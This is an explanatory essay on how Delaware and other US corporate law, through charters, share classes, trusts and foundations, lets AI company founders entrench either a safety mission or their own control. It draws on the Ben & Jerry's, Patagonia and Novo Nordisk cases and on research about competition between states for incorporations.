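# Whether flexible corporate law lets AI founders entrench safety missions or entrench themselves

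## How incorporation and charters decide who controls a company

The founders of a US corporation choose which state's law to form it under. They also write its charter, or certificate of incorporation, and file it with that state. The charter outranks the company's other internal documents and sets the classes of shares, the votes each class carries and the purpose of the business. These choices strongly influence who will control the company years later, when outside investors may own most of it.

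Companies that develop advanced AI have used this freedom in unusual ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have built stated missions into their legal structures, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has moved from Delaware law to Texas law. Defenders argue that when founders choose a state's law and write uncommon voting rules, they protect a safety mission from investors who want quicker returns, while critics argue that they protect themselves from anyone who might hold them to account. Both arguments depend on a small body of corporate law.

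### Why a Californian company can live under another state's law

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders, even if its offices and staff are elsewhere. The US Supreme Court reasoned in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that a company might face conflicting demands if several states could regulate those relations. For example, one state could treat a shareholder vote as valid while another treated it as void.

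A company needs very little connection to Delaware to incorporate there. Section 101(a) of the state's *General Corporation Law* lets anyone form a corporation by filing a charter, wherever they live. The company must have a registered office and agent in the state, but its board may meet elsewhere. An AI developer can therefore keep its whole workforce in San Francisco while Delaware law determines who elects its directors. If its founders had filed in Texas, Texas law would apply instead.

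The doctrine covers only internal matters. A company that employs people and sells products in California has to follow California employment and consumer law, and federal securities law applies when it sells shares to the public. A safety statute that covers AI developers operating in California still applies to those whose founders incorporated elsewhere. By choosing where to incorporate, founders choose the rules that decide who gives orders inside the company and who can sue over those orders.

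### How shareholders, directors and officers divide power

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code places a company's management under a board of directors rather than its shareholders, and every other state has an equivalent provision, according to Open Casebook, a collection of law-school teaching texts. Officers, such as the chief executive, handle daily operations. The bylaws, a rulebook that ranks below the charter, either set out how the company selects its officers or let the board decide. In a young company, one founder may be the largest shareholder, a director and the chief executive at once, which makes the three roles easy to confuse.

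Shareholders influence a company mainly by voting. They elect the board and approve fundamental changes such as mergers and charter amendments, as Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting* explains. Under section 141(k), holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote can usually remove a director with or without cause. Shareholders cannot fire a chief executive themselves, but if they have the votes, they can replace the directors, and the new directors can fire the chief executive.

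A charter can slow shareholders' efforts to replace the board. Section 141(d) lets a company divide its directors into up to three groups whose terms end in different years. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause, unless the charter allows removal without cause. If the three groups are equal in size, shareholders need two annual elections to replace a majority.

Amending the charter takes two steps under section 242(b) of the Delaware Code. The board first adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it. Shareholders cannot start the process themselves, so a board can block a change by declining to propose it.

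Founders can make changes harder still, because a charter may require more than a majority vote for any corporate action. Section 242(b)(4) protects the requirement itself, so if a charter requires 80 percent approval to change the company's purpose, removing that requirement also takes 80 percent. Without some such protection, a purpose clause is fairly weak, because the law expressly lets a company change its purposes by ordinary amendment. The board and a majority of the votes could then remove a safety mission from the charter.

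### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to use their power for the benefit of others. They owe two such duties to the company and its shareholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to Delaware corporate law. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. If directors meet both, courts generally defer to their decisions under the business judgment rule, even when a decision turns out badly.

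*Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, describes directors as having a duty to protect the corporation's interests and to act in the shareholders' best interests. Directors of an ordinary corporation who postpone a profitable AI product for safety reasons would normally defend the delay as good for shareholders in the long run, and the business judgment rule gives them considerable room to do so. Their defense is weaker if they declare that shareholders' interests do not count. Founders who want other interests to count in their own right can form a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

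Shareholders who control a company can owe fiduciary duties as well. The issue usually arises when the controller stands on both sides of a deal, for example when a company buys another business that its controlling founder owns. Section 144(b) of the Delaware Code lists several ways to protect such a deal from a fiduciary lawsuit:

- A committee of at least two disinterested directors, with power to reject the deal, approves it in good faith and without gross negligence.
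- The deal depends from the outset on a vote of the disinterested shareholders, and a majority of the votes they cast, informed and uncoerced, favours it.
- The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

A controller who wants to take the company private needs both the committee's approval and the shareholder vote, or must show that the deal is fair. Outside these protections, a shareholder can challenge a disloyal transaction, often through a derivative suit, which the shareholder brings on the company's behalf. The duties thus constrain founders who already have control but do not remove that control.

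### Default rules and mandatory rules

Founders get most of their freedom to rewrite these rules from Section 102(b)(1). It lets a charter include any provision for managing the company, or for defining the powers of its directors and shareholders, as long as the provision is not "contrary to the laws of this State". Whether founders can change a particular rule therefore depends on whether it is a default rule, which applies unless the charter replaces it, or a mandatory rule, which applies regardless of the charter.

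Voting is the standard example of a default rule. Under section 212(a) of the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Section 151(a) allows classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers. According to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151*, Facebook and Google used that section to issue founders shares with ten votes each. The public received shares with one vote or none.

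Even the board's authority is a default rule. Section 141(a) lets a charter transfer some or all of the board's powers to other people, who then take on the duties that come with them. Under section 102(d), most charter provisions may depend on events outside the document, including a decision by an outside person or body. A founder could use these sections to keep decision-making power for life or to give an independent safety panel a say over product releases.

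Section 102(b)(7) contains a mandatory rule. A charter may free directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty, acts in bad faith or transactions that brought them an improper personal benefit. Neither a shareholder vote nor wording in the charter can remove this limit. Section 102(f) also bars charters from making shareholders who sue over the company's internal affairs pay the other side's legal fees.

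Mandatory rules can also help whoever holds a privileged position. Under section 242(b)(2), if an amendment would adversely change the special rights of one class of shares, that class votes on it separately, even if the charter gives it no such vote. This stops a founder from stripping rights from a class that outside investors hold, but also stops investors from stripping a founder's class of its extra powers. Overall, Delaware's mandatory rules restrict how controllers behave much more than who may become one.

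### Why Delaware became the usual choice, and what it earns

Delaware adopted a permissive corporation law in 1899, modelled on that of neighbouring New Jersey, then the leading home for large companies. Delaware took the lead after New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, and has kept it partly because lawyers and investors everywhere know Delaware's rules. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* attributes the state's popularity to its flexible statutes, its specialist business court (the Court of Chancery), its expert lawyers and its fast filing office. The report comes from the agency that handles incorporations there and has an interest in promoting them, but its point about the court has merit, because a long record of decided cases makes it easier to predict whether an unusual charter will survive a challenge.

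More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware. At the end of 2025 the state had about 2.29 million registered entities, of which 425,765 were corporations and most of the rest were limited liability companies. Founders formed 74,716 new corporations there in 2025, 28 percent more than in 2024. But Delaware's share of companies newly listing on the stock market fell from 81.4 percent in the previous annual report, as cited in Choose Delaware's promotional article *No DExit*, to nearly 70 percent in the Division of Corporations' latest figures. The drop may not last, because one year's listings are a small and variable group, though these companies' lawyers have looked hard at where to incorporate.

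In the year to June 30, 2026, Delaware collected $1.33 billion in franchise tax, an annual charge on corporations formed under its law, according to preliminary figures in the Delaware Department of Finance's *FY26 June Monthly Report* (2026). Taxes on partnerships and limited liability companies, together with filing fees, brought the total to $2.11 billion. After refunds, that is about 30 percent of the revenue of the General Fund, the state's main operating account, and roughly $2,000 per resident.

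Bouthier (2026), in *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy*, gives a higher estimate of the contribution, at more than a third of the operating budget. The difference may be due to abandoned property, such as uncashed cheques and forgotten accounts, much of which Delaware receives from companies incorporated there. Including it, net of refunds, would raise the share to about 35 percent.

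Corporations make up less than a fifth of Delaware's entities but pay well over half of this money. Franchise tax receipts rose by only 0.4 percent in the latest year, despite the surge in new corporations, which suggests that the revenue depends mostly on large, established companies. Their departure would hurt the state's finances, and state officials pay attention to whether they are satisfied with Delaware. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told a state revenue panel that Senate Bill 21, a 2025 law that rewrote the rules on controllers' deals, had helped to settle companies' "potential anxiety or unease about Delaware", as Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported.

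### One founder, two charters

Imagine an AI company with one million shares. Its founder holds 100,000, or 10 percent, and outside investors hold the other 900,000. The board has five seats.

Under a plain charter, every share has one vote and all shareholders vote together. If the investors agree, they can fill all five board seats, remove any director the founder favours and, through the new board, dismiss the founder as chief executive. The founder also cannot block a charter amendment, since the investors need only 500,001 votes to pass one once the board has proposed it. The founder is left with a tenth of any dividend and whatever influence comes from doing the job well.

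The charter could instead put the founder's shares in a separate class, Class F, and give that class the right to elect three of the five directors, as section 141(d) permits. The founder would then choose a majority of the board, though each share would still have one vote on everything else and the founder would still receive a tenth of any dividend. The investors could not remove those three directors without cause, because section 141(k) reserves that vote to the class that elected them. They also could not amend the charter to end the arrangement, because the founder's directors would have to propose the amendment and Class F would have to approve it in a separate vote.

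The founder's power still has limits. Changing the rest of the charter takes a majority of all the shares, so the founder would need more than 400,000 votes from investors. The three directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, and investors can sue if the directors let the founder loot the company.

Suppose the company's researchers find that a new model is dangerous, and the board postpones its release. Under the plain charter, investors who resent the lost revenue can elect directors who will release it. The Class F charter prevents this, but it also lets the founder release the model when the investors are alarmed, because the same three seats are enough to carry the decision.

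## The difference between entrenching a mission and entrenching a founder

The Class F charter entrenches a person, whatever that person does with the board seats. Founders can also write a charter that protects a purpose. People who argue about AI companies often treat the two as the same, because whoever writes the purpose usually also gets the seats.

### What the terms mean

Entrenchment means making a power or a rule hard for others to remove. Class F entrenches a power, and an 80 percent voting requirement can entrench a rule. A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to entrench a company's stated purpose, so that the company keeps to it even when its owners or managers change.

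Founder control is the founders' power to decide shareholder votes or board seats, whatever share of the company they own. It can exist without entrenchment. For example, a founder who owns 60 percent of a company's ordinary shares wins every ordinary vote, but loses that power by selling the shares. Insulation from investors means that outside shareholders who dislike the board's decisions cannot block or reverse them by voting. The table shows how these features can occur separately.

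| Arrangement | Founder control | Mission lock | Insulation from investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder elects three of five directors, but investors can veto the budget | Yes | No | No |
| No holder has control, and changing the purpose takes 80 percent of the votes | No | Yes | No |
| Directors serve staggered terms, with no founder and no stated mission | No | No | Yes, until the second election |
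| The founder holds Class F | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trustees who own no shares elect the board and must uphold a purpose | No | Yes | Yes |

The 80 percent rule is a weak lock on its own, because investors could keep the wording and elect directors who read it loosely.

### Four questions to put to any structure

1. Who holds the power? The answer should name whoever can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and anyone with a veto.
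2. What purpose binds them, and who can enforce it? A purpose constrains little if nobody has both the right to go to court over it and a reason to do so.
3. Who can change the arrangement? This includes changes to lesser documents, such as bylaws that set out who may serve as a director.
4. What happens when the holder leaves or abandons the mission? Death, retirement, a sale and a change of mind may each have a different answer.

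Suppose the Class F founder believes in the mission, keeps to it for twenty years and then dies. The shares pass to heirs, who elect three directors and have no duty to share the founder's views. If the charter instead converts Class F into ordinary shares at death, the investors take over the board. Under either arrangement, the founder's good faith protects the mission only while the founder is alive.

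A founder who stays and drops the mission is harder to deal with, because nothing formally changes. A founder who releases models faster takes nothing from the company, so the business judgment rule will usually protect the decision. A safety purpose in the charter would help a little, but the founder's three directors would still decide what it required from day to day.

If investors are more cautious than the founder, insulating the founder from them protects the risk-taker. Pension funds that own shares in thousands of companies could lose more from an AI disaster than they would ever earn from the company that caused it, while the founder might care most about beating a rival. The safety case for insulation therefore depends on whether founders are more careful than investors, which may vary by company.

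Independent trustees may have a different weakness. Five trustees with no shares and no ties to management might elect the board but have no technical staff and learn about test results from the chief executive. The chief executive would then hold much of their formal power in practice, by choosing what they see. Independence removes a motive for betraying the mission, but trustees also need access to documents, expert help and a budget that management cannot cut.

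### Ben & Jerry's: authority without shares

Unilever, a consumer-goods group, bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The merger agreement gave an independent board "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing from one side of a later dispute. Independent directors made up most of the board and chose their own successors. They could stop the chief executive from launching products, changing product standards or licensing the trademark. Unilever had to remove an independent director if a majority of them asked in writing, but could not remove one otherwise. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," said Unilever's chief counsel at the time, according to the filing.

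The lock seems to have had some effect for two decades. According to the filing, the board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients. Then in 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and Unilever responded by selling the local business to the Israeli licensee. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees voting against. The parties settled in December 2022.

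The independent directors sued again in 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked statements on Gaza and Donald Trump and had forced out a chief executive who cooperated with them. They also alleged that it had restricted managers' communication with the board, which would have left the directors about as ill-informed as the trustees. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

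In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, according to the filing, Magnum adopted new eligibility rules for Ben & Jerry's directors, including a nine-year term limit that counted past service. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by late January six of the eight directors were gone, leaving two with links to Magnum and Unilever. Magnum says the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*.

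On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the company's charitable foundation a right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules.

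The agreement was weak on the second and third questions. It stated a purpose and named its guardians, but only the company itself, which Magnum owns, clearly had the right to sue on the company's behalf. The agreement also barred Magnum from removing directors, but Magnum said it could change who qualified to be one. The court has not decided whether that was a breach. Even if the former directors win, they will have spent much of a year off the board while Magnum ran the business.

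Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports Magnum's accusation against the former chair, Anuradha Mittal. Mittal has sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Whoever is right, the agreement left it to the other guardians to remove a bad one. This protected the board from the owner, but it would also have protected a director who deserved to be removed.

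The company announced three new independent directors in late August and said it would replace the foundation. Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that Ben Cohen, one of the founders, argued that the company had added the directors improperly and was undermining the mission's independence, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The foundation says it will close by the end of the year because Magnum cut its funding, but Magnum disputes this account. Brady (2026) reports in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that sales grew by 9 percent over the first nine months of 2026 and that the chief executive says the brand still pursues its social mission. Cohen can campaign against Magnum, but he has no formal role and cannot outvote it.

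### Patagonia: giving the guardians the votes

Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the clothing company Patagonia, and his family avoided this split between guardian and owner when they gave the company away in September 2022. All the voting shares, 2 percent of the total, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98 percent, which carry no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. Because the trust holds all the votes, no outside owner can change the rules for choosing directors.

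The family gave up its financial stake but still guides the trust and oversees its leadership. Patagonia therefore combines a mission lock with something close to founder control, though the family can no longer get rich by selling the company. Enforcement is less certain. A purpose trust serves an aim rather than named people, so it has no ordinary beneficiaries who could sue careless trustees. The trust's documents have to give that job to someone, and that person has to be willing to do it. The arrangement is only four years old and the family is still involved, so it has not yet been tested on the fourth question.

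Few AI founders could copy the Chouinards' arrangement directly. The Chouinards had no outside investors to persuade, and their profitable business could pay for its own growth. A company that needs billions of dollars for computing has to offer investors something in return, and they often ask for voting rights.

### What Danish foundations show about survival

Denmark has far more experience with this kind of ownership. An industrial foundation is an independent non-profit body that controls a business, usually with the main aim of preserving it. Nobody owns the foundation, and its board typically appoints its own successors. Public supervision partly answers the enforcement question. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) lists government oversight among the system's basic elements.

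The best-known example is the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about three-quarters of the votes and little more than a quarter of the capital, because its shares carry ten times the votes of those the public can buy. Dual-class stock usually keeps founders in charge in the United States, but here it keeps control with an institution that has outlived the company's founders. In October 2025 the foundation demanded a wider overhaul of the company's board than the directors would accept, and the other shareholders did not have the votes to stop it. Seven directors, including the chair, agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chair took over as chair of the company.

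*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 others, using annual data from 2003 to 2012 and excluding financial firms and very small ones. It estimated that a foundation-owned firm had a 30 percent chance of surviving past 40 years, against 10 percent for the rest. A Copenhagen Business School article for a general audience, *Industrial foundations live forever*, makes the larger claim that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies.

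Part of the survival gap comes from how foundations acquire companies. A founder often donates a business about 30 years after starting it, so firms that failed early never became foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared firms that had reached age 30. By age 60, 80 percent of the ordinary firms had disappeared, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison is fairer, but founders may still have chosen foundations for companies that were already strong. The study also counted many takeovers as failures to survive. Foundations rarely sell, so some of the extra survival only means that the companies weren't sold.

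Other differences were smaller. Foundation-owned firms financed 52 percent of their assets with equity rather than debt or other liabilities, compared with 42 percent at other firms, which makes them better able to withstand losses. They scored 0.48 on a zero-to-one index of long-term behaviour, and other firms scored 0.46. Among large firms, they scored lower than others on the investment part of the index, though the data on research spending were poor. Once the researchers allowed for size, profits and industry, foundation-owned firms were no less likely than family firms to close or be taken over, which suggests that committed families can keep a company going about as well as a foundation can.

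One result suggests that guardians without a profit motive do not necessarily grow complacent. After a year of losses, managers were more likely to leave a foundation-owned firm than an ordinary one, although the researchers could not tell resignations from dismissals. The difference in departures was not statistically significant among large firms.

The study did not test whether foundation ownership improves financial performance, and evidence elsewhere is mixed. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) points to many highly successful companies long controlled by self-appointing boards. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* compared foundation-owned firms with similar family firms and found the foundation-owned firms' financial performance somewhat weak. A 28-country study, described by one of its researchers in IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives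 Sustainable Success*, found that foundation-owned firms scored about 8 points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings and remained financially competitive. The Danish work also calls for some caution because nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research project behind it, as Thomsen and colleagues disclosed in a 2019 *Corrigendum*.

The larger problem for AI is that these foundations usually aim first to ensure the company's survival, and the Danish figures suggest that they succeed. A safety mission might require a company to abandon its best product or even close, and a foundation with a duty to keep the business alive could resist that decision. Long survival is therefore evidence of durable entrenchment, but not of faithfulness to a safety mission.

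Thomsen and colleagues note that US law heavily penalises foundations that hold a controlling interest of 20 percent or more in a business. American founders who want a similar lock therefore generally have to build it from trusts, special share classes and charter terms.

### When founders say they are the best protection

Some founders argue that protecting their own control protects the mission, because it is safest in their hands. Anthropic's founders do this when they present themselves as "stewards". The argument has strengths. Founders know why they started the company and may notice a gradual change of direction that a part-time trustee would miss. They can also adapt a mission to new facts, which matters in AI, where a safety rule that makes sense today may be useless in five years. Ben & Jerry's shows how much a written promise can depend on who controls the shares. If Cohen and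 his co-founder, Jerry Greenfield, had still held the votes in 2025, they would not have needed a judge to keep the independent board in place.

Cohen and Greenfield did not hold the votes because they had been free to sell the company and had done so. Founders can believe in a mission and still give it up under pressure, for money, or because they are tired. The freedom to adapt a mission also makes it easy to abandon it gradually. If the founder alone decides what the mission requires, nothing the founder does can count as a breach, and no one can test the claim that the founder is its best protector.

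To test whether founder control protects a mission, founders would have to state in advance what the mission demands, such as which test results would delay a product. Outsiders could then look at decisions in which keeping to the mission meant losing money, status or a lead over a rival. A delay is weak evidence of a founder's commitment if the founder gave up little. Outsiders would also need to know what investors wanted at the time, because founder control protected the mission only if investors would have chosen differently. Companies could help by publishing outside shareholders' votes separately from the founders' votes.

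The limits that founders accept are also evidence of their commitment to the mission. Suppose a charter let an independent panel convert the founder's special shares into ordinary ones if it found that the founder had abandoned the mission. If the panel would rule against a faithful founder 5 percent of the time and an unfaithful one 60 percent of the time, the faithful founder would have much less to fear, so agreeing to the panel would count in a founder's favour. Refusal would be harder to interpret, since a sincere founder might expect ill-informed panel members to make far more mistakes. Such a founder could propose a panel with better access to information. A founder who rejected every version would be asking investors and the public to rely on character alone.

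Other companies with dual-class stock can show how the effects of founder control tend to change over time, though few of them had a safety mission. Evidence about a particular founder often comes only after the mission has become expensive and the shares have been sold. By then, a founder with entrenched control can refuse any new limit, so investors who want one have to ask for it before they invest.

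## The argument that competition between states favours those in control

State legislatures set the limits within which founders and investors bargain over control. William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that states were loosening those limits to please the people who decide where companies incorporate. Delaware was by then the legal home of 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Cary examined several recent Delaware Supreme Court decisions, found them too favourable to management and concluded that states were in a race to the bottom. Kahan (2023) points out in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* that this conclusion depends on knowing how Delaware's law compares with the best possible law.

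Charter competition is rivalry among states to attract incorporations through their corporate law. Managerial capture is the shaping of that law to suit the managers or controllers who choose where to incorporate. Cary thought that the competition produced the capture. Bebchuk (1992), in *Federalism and the Corporation*, gave the claim a narrower form, which Bebchuk and Ferrell (1999), in *Federalism and Takeover Law*, later restated and applied to takeovers. In this version competition may work well for many rules and badly for a few important ones. The argument runs as follows:

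1. States earn money from incorporations, so they try to win new ones and keep those they have.
2. Managers or controlling shareholders decide where a company incorporates.
3. On some rules, their interests differ from those of the other shareholders.
4. Market pressure is too weak to make them choose what is best for the other shareholders anyway.
5. On those rules, states therefore supply law that favours the people in control.

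### Whether states compete at all

Delaware has a financial motive to attract incorporations because they supply a large part of its budget, but most other states do not. In articles from 2001 and 2002, Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued that Delaware was the only state actively competing. Most others charged a low flat tax, or taxed companies on their in-state business regardless of where they were incorporated, so an extra incorporation brought in almost nothing. No other state had taken an expensive step such as creating an equivalent of Delaware's Court of Chancery.

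Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani agreed that only Delaware competed, but thought other states had given up because Delaware would copy any improvement they made. Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor and leading defender of the system, held that several states do compete. She found that states that relied more on franchise tax adopted new corporate-law provisions faster. Kahan replies that most states stood to gain too little revenue for it to explain the pattern.

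Nevada has since become a clearer example of a second competitor. Kahan puts its share of companies that incorporate outside their home state at about 6 to 7 percent. In 2003, Nevada raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100. When its legislators were considering broader protection from lawsuits for directors and officers, a director of several public companies wrote that the change would make up for higher fees, according to the legal magazine Delaware Lawyer (2024).

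Competition has grown since 2024, when SpaceX left Delaware for Texas. Delaware lost a net 11 large public companies between the start of 2024 and mid-2025, after a net gain of four in the previous two years, according to Analysis Group's *DExit Trends*. Shareholders had 29 proposed moves to vote on in the 2025 annual meeting season, up from 17 a year earlier, according to Glass Lewis' *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025*.

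Managers may get the law they want even if competition between states is weak. Executives of large local employers can lobby their home state, and the legal scholar Bill Carney has argued that such lobbying explains many laws against hostile takeovers. The law would then favour managers, as the capture argument claims, but because of lobbying rather than competition between states.

A long-run comparison by Brian Cheffins, Steven Bank and Harwell Wells gives some support to that possibility. They scored shareholders' rights since 1899 under Delaware law, Illinois law and the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states adopt. Kahan reports that two of their three indexes fell modestly and the third showed a mixed trend, with a similar pattern in all three bodies of law. Illinois and the drafters of the template competed little for most of that period, so competition may not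 have caused the decline.

### Who chooses the state

During the Nevada debate, state senator Mark James said that directors "are the ones who decide where to incorporate", according to Delaware Lawyer. This is only partly true of an established company. To change states, a company usually merges into a subsidiary formed in the new state. The board must recommend the merger, and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it. Managers with few shares can therefore block a move by not proposing it, but they need other shareholders' support to make one.

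Bebchuk and those who agree with him doubt that shareholders know enough to reject a bad proposal. This argument was more persuasive when individuals held most shares. Pension funds and mutual funds now vote on the same kind of question at many companies and can pay advisers to study it, so Kahan thinks they are unlikely to regularly approve moves that reduce a company's value. Managers may still have some room to favour themselves. If moving to any of three states would leave shareholders slightly better off, managers can propose the one that benefits managers most.

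When a founder holds most of the votes, a shareholder vote offers other investors little protection, because the founder can approve a move to another state's corporate law alone. Hired managers fear takeovers because a new owner may dismiss them. A controlling founder cannot lose the company to a hostile bidder but can lose a lawsuit over a deal with another of the founder's businesses. Kahan therefore expects hired managers to seek rules that protect them from shareholder votes and takeover bids, and large shareholders who run their companies to seek rules that make them hard to sue. Most of the older research concerns takeovers, so it is an imperfect guide to founder-controlled companies.

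A new company may choose where to incorporate without anyone carefully comparing the states' laws. Robert Anderson found that a start-up's law firm was one of the most important influences on where it incorporated. Sophisticated firms tended to recommend Delaware, while less sophisticated ones tended to recommend the home state. Brian Broughman, Jesse Fried and Darian Ibrahim found that start-ups with more out-of-state investors were more likely to choose Delaware, apparently because those investors already knew its law. Capture is a less natural explanation for a choice that founders make on their lawyers' advice or to reassure investors.

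### When market pressure fails

Bebchuk identified three kinds of rule for which competition between states is likely to work badly. The first has a large effect on the private interests of managers or controllers relative to its effect on share value. The second, which includes takeover law, affects how strongly markets can discipline managers. The third affects people who are neither managers nor shareholders.

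Managers can gain from a rule that lowers their company's value because they bear only part of the loss. Suppose they own 3 percent of a company worth $1 billion, and a rule that protects their jobs would cut its value by 2 percent, or $20 million. Their shares would lose $600,000, while the other shareholders would lose $19.4 million. The managers will want the rule if keeping their jobs is worth more than $600,000 to them. More generally, someone who owns a fraction *s* of the company gains from a rule that lowers its value by *L* whenever the private benefit, *B*, is greater than *s* × *L*. A founder with 40 percent would need a benefit of more than $8 million. Keeping a salary might not provide that much, but a favourable deal with another of the founder's companies could.

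Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a federal judge, set out the main objection to this argument in 1977. He argued that if a state lets managers take from shareholders, investors will pay less for shares in companies incorporated there. Those companies will pay more to raise money, and their low share prices will attract bidders who replace the managers. Managers who foresee this should choose a state whose law increases the company's value.

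Ahdieh (2012) observes that Cary described states competing for charters, while Winter's argument relies on managers competing for capital. We cannot infer from the number of states in the market how well investors discipline managers. A choice of states helps shareholders if that discipline is strong, because managers will use the choice to find better law, but if it is weak, managers can choose law that suits themselves.

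Takeover law can weaken the discipline Winter relied on. Bebchuk and Ferrell compare a law that is best for shareholders with one that makes hostile bids harder. Shares are worth less under the second law, and the lower price alone would make a takeover more likely. But if the law raises the cost of a bid enough, a takeover becomes less likely despite the lower price, and managers are more secure.

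Some defenders of state competition concede much of this. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, for example, accept that managers regularly reduce their companies' value by choosing protections against hostile bids. Bebchuk, in turn, thinks there is a limit to the shareholder losses managers will accept for a small benefit to themselves. Kahan concludes that the moderate versions of the two positions differ only in degree, if at all. Similarly, in a formal model by Bar-Gill, Barzuza and Bebchuk, in *The Market for Corporate Law*, competition leads to the best rules except where managers' private benefits are substantially at stake.

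### What Congress will tolerate

A state that wanted to favour controllers as much as possible would still have to consider Congress, which can override state corporate law. Federal law already governs insider trading, for example, and bars most company loans to senior officers. Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Delaware's Competition* (2003) that the threat of federal intervention makes it impossible to infer Delaware's motives from its law. Delaware may have adopted rules that are good for shareholders because it feared Congress, or kept bad ones because national politicians would have objected to better ones.

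Romano answers that Congress has left the core of corporate law, including fiduciary duties and the division of power between managers and shareholders, mostly to the states. Kahan and Edward Rock take a middle view. They think the threat of federal intervention is serious mainly when a scandal makes reform popular, and that managers and investors can otherwise keep Congress away. If they are right, controllers can expect considerable freedom as long as nobody abuses it badly enough to cause a national scandal.

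### Terms that buyers can price, and later changes

The capture argument is weakest when a company first sells shares to the public. Suppose founders and early backers own all of a company that would be worth $10 billion under ordinary terms, and they sell a fifth of it. If they choose a state and a charter that entrench the founders, and this makes the shares worth 5 percent less to anyone else, buyers who understand the terms will pay $1.9 billion instead of $2 billion. The sellers therefore have a reason to drop the terms unless control is worth at least $100 million to them.

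Founders therefore pay for entrenchment through a lower share price, but they can still choose it. New shareholders have less to complain about because they bought at a discount, provided they judged the terms correctly. Kahan sees no convincing reason why the market would consistently misprice a standard and public fact such as the state of incorporation. An unusual charter is harder to value because there may be no other company whose experience shows how its terms work in practice.

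Robert Daines and Michael Klausner studied the charters of companies that were going public. About 43 percent had boards with staggered terms, but only 6 percent had dual-class stock. Dual-class stock was less common at companies backed by venture capital or buyout funds, while staggered boards were about equally common with or without such backing. Buyers of the shares may have demanded a discount for dual-class stock, the stronger form of entrenchment, and largely ignored staggered boards. That would explain why so few companies chose dual-class stock even though any of them could have.

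Buyers have no such chance when people already in control change the terms. If the company in the example listed under ordinary terms and then adopted the entrenching ones, the public shareholders would have paid $2 billion for shares worth $1.9 billion. They could vote against the change, but a founder with a majority could outvote them. A legislature can have the same effect without any vote at the company by amending the law that governs the company.

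Bebchuk and Ferrell argue that a company may gain little by incorporating in a strict state, because buyers of its shares know that its managers could later move it elsewhere or that the state could relax its law. Careful buyers may therefore offer less from the start. A founder who wanted buyers to fully value the strict rules would have to give up the power to escape them, perhaps through a charter term requiring outside shareholders to approve any move.

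### What studies of Delaware companies found

The earliest studies measured how share prices responded when companies announced plans to reincorporate in another state. Most of the moves were to Delaware, and prices typically rose by about 1 percent. This suggests that shareholders did not expect the moves to harm them. But shareholders had to approve the moves, so managers may never have proposed the most harmful ones. The studies also provide little evidence about companies whose managers chose to stay under a law that suited them.

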